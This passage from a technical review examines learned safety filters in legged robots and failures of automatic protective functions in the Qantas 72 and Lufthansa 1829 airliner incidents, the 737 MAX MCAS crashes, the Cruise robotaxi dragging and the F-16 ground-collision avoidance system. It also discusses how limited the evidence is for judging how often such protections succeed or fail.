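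As attacker, the filtered robot won seven of ten trials and avoided safety violations in eight. As defender, it won seven of ten and avoided violations in nine. The best of the four other designs won five trials as attacker and was safe in six, and won six as defender and was safe in eight. Over both roles, the filtered robot was safe in 17 of 20 trials and the best other design in 14. If the two were equally safe, a gap this large would arise by chance nearly half the time. But the person moved faster on average against the filtered robot than against the others, with mean peak speeds of 2.1 and 2.4 metres per second in the two roles, so the filtered robot probably had the harder test.

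The other designs played against the person without the filter, so only the simulations can separate the effect of the filter from that of training with it. When Wu and colleagues added the filter to the four other controllers after training, they avoided violations in 69 to 77 per cent of the simulated attack-and-defence games, compared with 88 per cent for the controller trained with the filter. A valid certificate would cover all five controllers, so this difference suggests that the learned filter fails in some situations, which a controller trained with it reaches less often. Wu and colleagues prove a result about competitive play for perfect filters and leave guarantees for imperfect ones to future work.

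In these trials, trackers on the robot and the person, with base stations at two corners of the field, supplied both positions. The robot never had to find its opponent with its own sensors, so the trials provide little evidence about the perception failures a robot would face among people.

### What survival outside the training range shows

Peak force can exaggerate how far outside its design range a robot has gone. The simulated adversary can pull at 50 newtons for any length of time, while a jerk on a rope may reach its peak only for an instant. If nothing else acted on a 15-kilogram robot, 50 newtons for half a second would change its speed by 1.7 metres per second, while 200 newtons for a tenth of a second would change it by 1.3. A robot that survives the stronger pull may therefore have met a milder disturbance than some in its training. Reporting force multiplied by duration would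 allow a fairer comparison.

The tests of falling left out many of the wrong assumptions discussed earlier. Neither Nguyen and colleagues nor the MAGICS team deliberately weakened a motor, falsified a joint reading, added an unknown load or pulled a robot while it crossed uneven ground. A force on the torso can't reproduce all of these conditions, just as a fixed extra force could not represent the payload on the simulated drone. Mestres and colleagues tested a Go2 on a slippery ramp, but that trial tested a statistical margin and involved no learned fallback.

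The tests also don't show whether performance declines gradually before the robot falls, because Nguyen and colleagues record each run only as safe or failed, together with the force. The S40 fell in a run that peaked at 52.7 newtons but stayed up in one that reached 70.5, and the Go2 fell at about 105 newtons but survived 215, so no single force separates the safe runs from the falls for either robot. This pattern fits a robot whose posture affects how hard a pull it can recover from, like the balancing robots described earlier, so that a slightly worse-timed pull can turn a recovery into a fall.

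The software could provide better evidence because it already calculates g, the height of the torso and knees above their limits. If the lowest value of g in each run shrank steadily as the pulls grew stronger, engineers would have some warning of the limit. If it stayed high until the robot suddenly fell, a long record of survived pulls would not show how close the next pull might come to causing a fall.

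## Failures and limits in road vehicles and aircraft

Airliners, fighter jets and robotaxis carry automatic functions that override the pilot or the driving software when danger seems near. When one of these functions does harm, investigators can often reconstruct the sensor readings and commands to a fraction of a second and trace the accident to a false assumption. In the aircraft cases below, a human pilot is the main controller and the automatic functions follow fixed rules, while the robotaxi used learned components.

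### Qantas flight 72: one faulty unit out of three

A wing stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the air, is too large. To prevent this, the flight control computers on many Airbus aircraft push the nose down when the measured angle gets too large, whatever the pilot commands. This protection works much like a safety filter, and it assumes the measured angle is right.

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), three units supplied the angle of attack, and the computers normally used the average of units 1 and 2. If either differed clearly from the other two readings, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This handled a single false spike well, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the stored value expired,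 could enter the calculation.

Unit 1 began to send false values on all its channels. Its processor was probably mislabelling values, so that an altitude, for example, could arrive labelled as an angle. The unit marked its inertial data as invalid but its air data, including the angle of attack, as valid. Two minutes later, spikes with the critical spacing got through, and the computers commanded the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew, and 12 of the injuries were serious. A second, weaker dive followed less than three minutes after the first.

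Maintenance data published by the ATSB show that all three primary flight control computers logged a problem with unit 1 in the minute the spikes began. The autopilot disconnected at about the same time because the units disagreed. The computers nevertheless kept using unit 1's angle of attack. The pilots received a stream of caution messages, many of them spurious, and the first message to name the air-data part of unit 1 appeared half an hour after the first dive. In the same minute as the second dive, faults in several flight control computers switched the aircraft to alternate law, a simpler mode with fewer protections, and it did not dive again.

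Airbus gave crews a procedure for this failure and redesigned the algorithm. The unit's maker committed to improving its self-test. Airbus had not found the flaw through peer reviews, a safety assessment, simulations or tests when it developed the system in 1991 and 1992.

The flaw was nevertheless within the certification limits. The ATSB classed its effect as "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic", and knew of no other such dive in over 28 million flight hours. With only one event, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 5 million hours to one in a billion. One in a billion is the highest rate allowed for a catastrophic effect, so the finding depended on the ATSB's judgement that the flaw was very unlikely to cause anything worse than it did.

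### Lufthansa flight 1829: the correct sensor outvoted

Comparing three sensors works only if no more than one is faulty. On 5 November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze as it climbed out of Bilbao with 109 people on board. The German accident investigation bureau, BFU (2015), found that their recorded values had stuck at 4.2 and 4.6 degrees.

The protection acts when the angle exceeds a threshold, which falls as the aircraft's speed approaches the speed of sound. As the aircraft accelerated, the threshold fell below the frozen readings. At 67.5 per cent of the speed of sound, the threshold was 4.2 degrees and the computed angle was 0.3 degrees above it. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the protection took effect and lowered the nose.

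If h is the threshold minus the measured angle, lowering the nose normally reduces the angle and brings h back above zero. With the sensors frozen, lowering the nose could not reduce the measured angle. The aircraft also sped up, reaching 79 per cent of the speed of sound by the time it was level again, and the higher speed lowered the threshold further. The correction therefore pushed h further below zero, and nothing in the control loop would have stopped this.

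The co-pilot pulled the stick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft kept descending at up to 4,000 feet per minute. The captain then took over, pulled the stick fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet, after losing about 4,000 feet. Meanwhile, the computers rejected the only correct one of the three angles because it differed from the other two.

For most of the next hour, the captain had to hold the stick more than halfway back to stay level. The crew found no written procedure for the situation and exchanged text messages with technicians on the ground. They switched off the third unit, which made no difference. When they switched off the second, the computers no longer had enough accepted sources to run the protection, and the aircraft went into alternate law. It then flew normally and landed safely.

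As a first remedy, Airbus told crews in December 2014 to disable the protection by switching off two of the three units if this happened. The European regulator made the procedure mandatory the next day. Airbus warned that in some cases even pulling the stick fully back might not stop the dive. It called the procedure provisional while it worked on a permanent solution.

Comparing the sensors with each other could not expose this fault, because the two frozen ones agreed. Checking how each sensor's reading changed over time might have exposed it, because a healthy sensor would be very unlikely to give a constant reading for six minutes or more while the aircraft climbed over 10,000 feet, as both of these did.

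Angle-of-attack sensors that freeze at a low angle can have the opposite effect and keep the protection from acting in a real stall. The Flight Safety Foundation describes an A320 that crashed off Perpignan in November 2008, killing all seven people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors, and the crew, unaware of this, stalled the aircraft during low-speed checks at a fairly low altitude.

### Why MCAS was not a fallback controller

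The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. It relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false sensor readings made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. Both aircraft crashed, killing everyone on board.

Boeing added MCAS to adjust how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack, not to act as a fallback controller. MCAS overrode the pilots, but it did not take over the flying or aim for a state from which the aircraft could stay safe. It also did not check whether there was enough altitude left for another nose-down command. A fallback controller for the whole aircraft would have needed a safe set that included altitude. The pilots had to recover the aircraft themselves while MCAS repeatedly commanded the nose down.

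### The Cruise robotaxi: pulling over after a collision

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian at a crossing and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over with her trapped underneath.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes how the software was meant to respond to a collision. The car would either pull over out of traffic or stay where it was, depending on what it had hit, where and how hard. The design therefore assumed that the car could locate the impact.

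The car's software mistook a frontal impact with the woman for a side impact, according to a reconstruction by the engineering firm Exponent that Cruise (2024) released in redacted form. The software located an impact using the object's position just beforehand. The woman was so close to the front of the car that its body hid all but one raised leg from the LiDAR sensors used for this. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, which called for a stop in the outermost lane instead of the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered.

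The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge wrongly labelled, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place. If either the impact location or the map had been correct, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

The software was designed to cope with failing to recognise the pedestrian, but not with an error in her estimated position. After a collision, it treated everything that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian, so it did not need to recognise her as one.

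The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. A wheel slipped 3.8 seconds after the impact because her body resisted the movement. Two seconds later, a monitor detected a mismatch between the rotation of the wheels and put the car into a degraded mode. The car came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. The monitor detected that the car was not moving as it should, but not why. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that without the monitor, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

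Exponent names the car's mistaken classification of the collision as a side impact as the root cause. Koopman, a safety engineer, objects more broadly to a car moving by itself after hitting something it has not identified. He thinks the car should first establish where everyone nearby is, including under the car, and that a short wait for a remote operator would be justified. Operators connected within five seconds of the impact, when the pull-over was already under way. Slightly delayed video had shown them the woman landing on the bonnet, so a wait of perhaps ten seconds could well have prevented the dragging.

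A robotaxi that waits in place can block traffic or an ambulance. San Francisco had already criticised Cruise for both, and Koopman suspects that this pressure influenced the design. He also points out that "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for the goal of such a manoeuvre, means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to the lowest level available.

Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems and wrote an update that it says would have kept the car stationary. The update corrects the response to one kind of collision, but a rule against moving while the impact location is uncertain would also cover errors that nobody has found yet.

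### The car's emergency braking

The Cruise case also provides field evidence on emergency braking at night. The woman landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car hit her, when it was 21.5 feet away and moving at about 18 miles per hour. Exponent calculated that this was the last moment at which a brake command could have prevented contact. The command came 0.53 seconds later, after the car had covered about two-thirds of the distance, and braking slowed it by only half a mile per hour before impact.

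Whether the car could have avoided her depends on when it should have started to react. If it had to wait until she was in its lane, it would have needed to brake with no detection delay to avoid her. But the Nissan had hit her 2.9 seconds before the second impact, in full view of the car's cameras. In Cruise's report, Exponent says that a collision may not have been avoidable even if the car had reacted to the first impact. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own braking calculation, which leaves more than two seconds to spare. Its claim that a human driver would probably not have stopped in time is better supported, since it allows 2 to 3 seconds for a person to react to an unexpected hazard at night.

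Before the crash, the car used a neural network to predict how other road users would move. According to Koopman, it sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but the higher speed left less time to react when she came back. The software also tracked the pedestrian and the Nissan but did not account for a possible collision between them.

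Neither analysis mentions weak brakes or a slippery road as a cause, so the crash is evidence only about detection and delay. If a test combines darkness with a wet road and reports only whether the car hit the target, its results can't show whether a collision was due to late detection or weak braking.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System has a much better public record. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed the system with Lockheed Martin, says it relies on GPS and a digital terrain database. It scans the terrain around the aircraft's present and projected position and starts a recovery at the last instant when the aircraft can still avoid the ground.

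The late start is deliberate. The Air Force's Air Combat Command requires the system to act only when necessary to prevent a collision. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a system that intervened early would interfere with their work. But a late start leaves little room for error. In the 2016 dive over Arizona, the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds, or more than 900 feet per second on average. At that rate, a jet falls at least 450 feet during a half-second delay.

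AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the count at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. AFRL also states that flying an intact aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 deaths, and that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these crashes. That would prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths, but this is the developer's estimate rather than a measured result.

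The system can fail when its terrain, position or attitude data are wrong. It cannot avoid a new mast or building that is missing from the terrain database. An error in the aircraft's position shifts all the mapped terrain relative to the aircraft. On a 30-degree mountainside, a horizontal error of 100 metres puts the ground 58 metres too high or too low. False attitude data could be worse, since they could cause the inverted dive that Hobbs and colleagues warned of. To guard against this, the system must not attempt a recovery while a supporting subsystem has failed, but the pilot then has no automatic protection.

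The recovery also assumes that the aircraft has enough lift to pull up as hard as predicted, much as the braking car relies on its predicted braking. In an invented example, a jet is diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres per second. If it can curve its path upwards with a net acceleration of 4 g, it loses about 470 metres of altitude before it is level. If damage or a heavy load reduces this to 3 g, it loses about 620 metres, and a recovery timed for 4 g starts too late.

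The consequences of a false alarm also differ between these functions. An unneeded climb in a fighter is usually harmless because there is rarely anything above it to hit. An unneeded dive in an airliner can injure passengers, and a road vehicle that pulls over unnecessarily can crush someone. A designer can accept more false alarms if the automatic action is safe even when it isn't needed.

### Which interventions anyone counts

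These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often protective functions work, because investigators study accidents in depth, while a successful intervention may leave only a log entry. Ordinary emergency braking has the same problem, since police reports cover crashes but usually not successful stops.

The faulty unit on the Qantas aircraft had failed in the same way on the same aircraft in September 2006. The ATSB learned of this from the airline's technical log when it investigated the 2008 accident. A unit on another of the airline's A330s failed in the same way in December 2008. Of these three known failures, only the one in the 2008 accident caused a dive. As for the benefits, nobody reports how many stalls the Airbus protection has prevented.

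The published figures for the F-16 are biased in the opposite direction, because they count successes. They leave out crashes that the system failed to prevent and recoveries that it started unnecessarily, so they do not establish a success rate. Even if the system had worked in 12 out of 12 emergencies, its true success rate could be as low as 78 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level.

Cruise described the October crash as its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. A single event over that distance is compatible with true rates from about one in 0.9 million miles to one in 200 million. Judging the fallback would instead require knowing what share of pull-overs after a collision made things worse. Cruise spent about three weeks searching its driving records and running simulations for similar circumstances, but its recall notice doesn't give that share.

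Counts of harmful fallback manoeuvres also depend on what companies report. Koopman notes that Cruise's first two reports on the crash to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, left out the dragging. Only the 30-day report mentioned it. Anyone counting from the first two reports would have recorded a collision started by another driver and no fallback failure.
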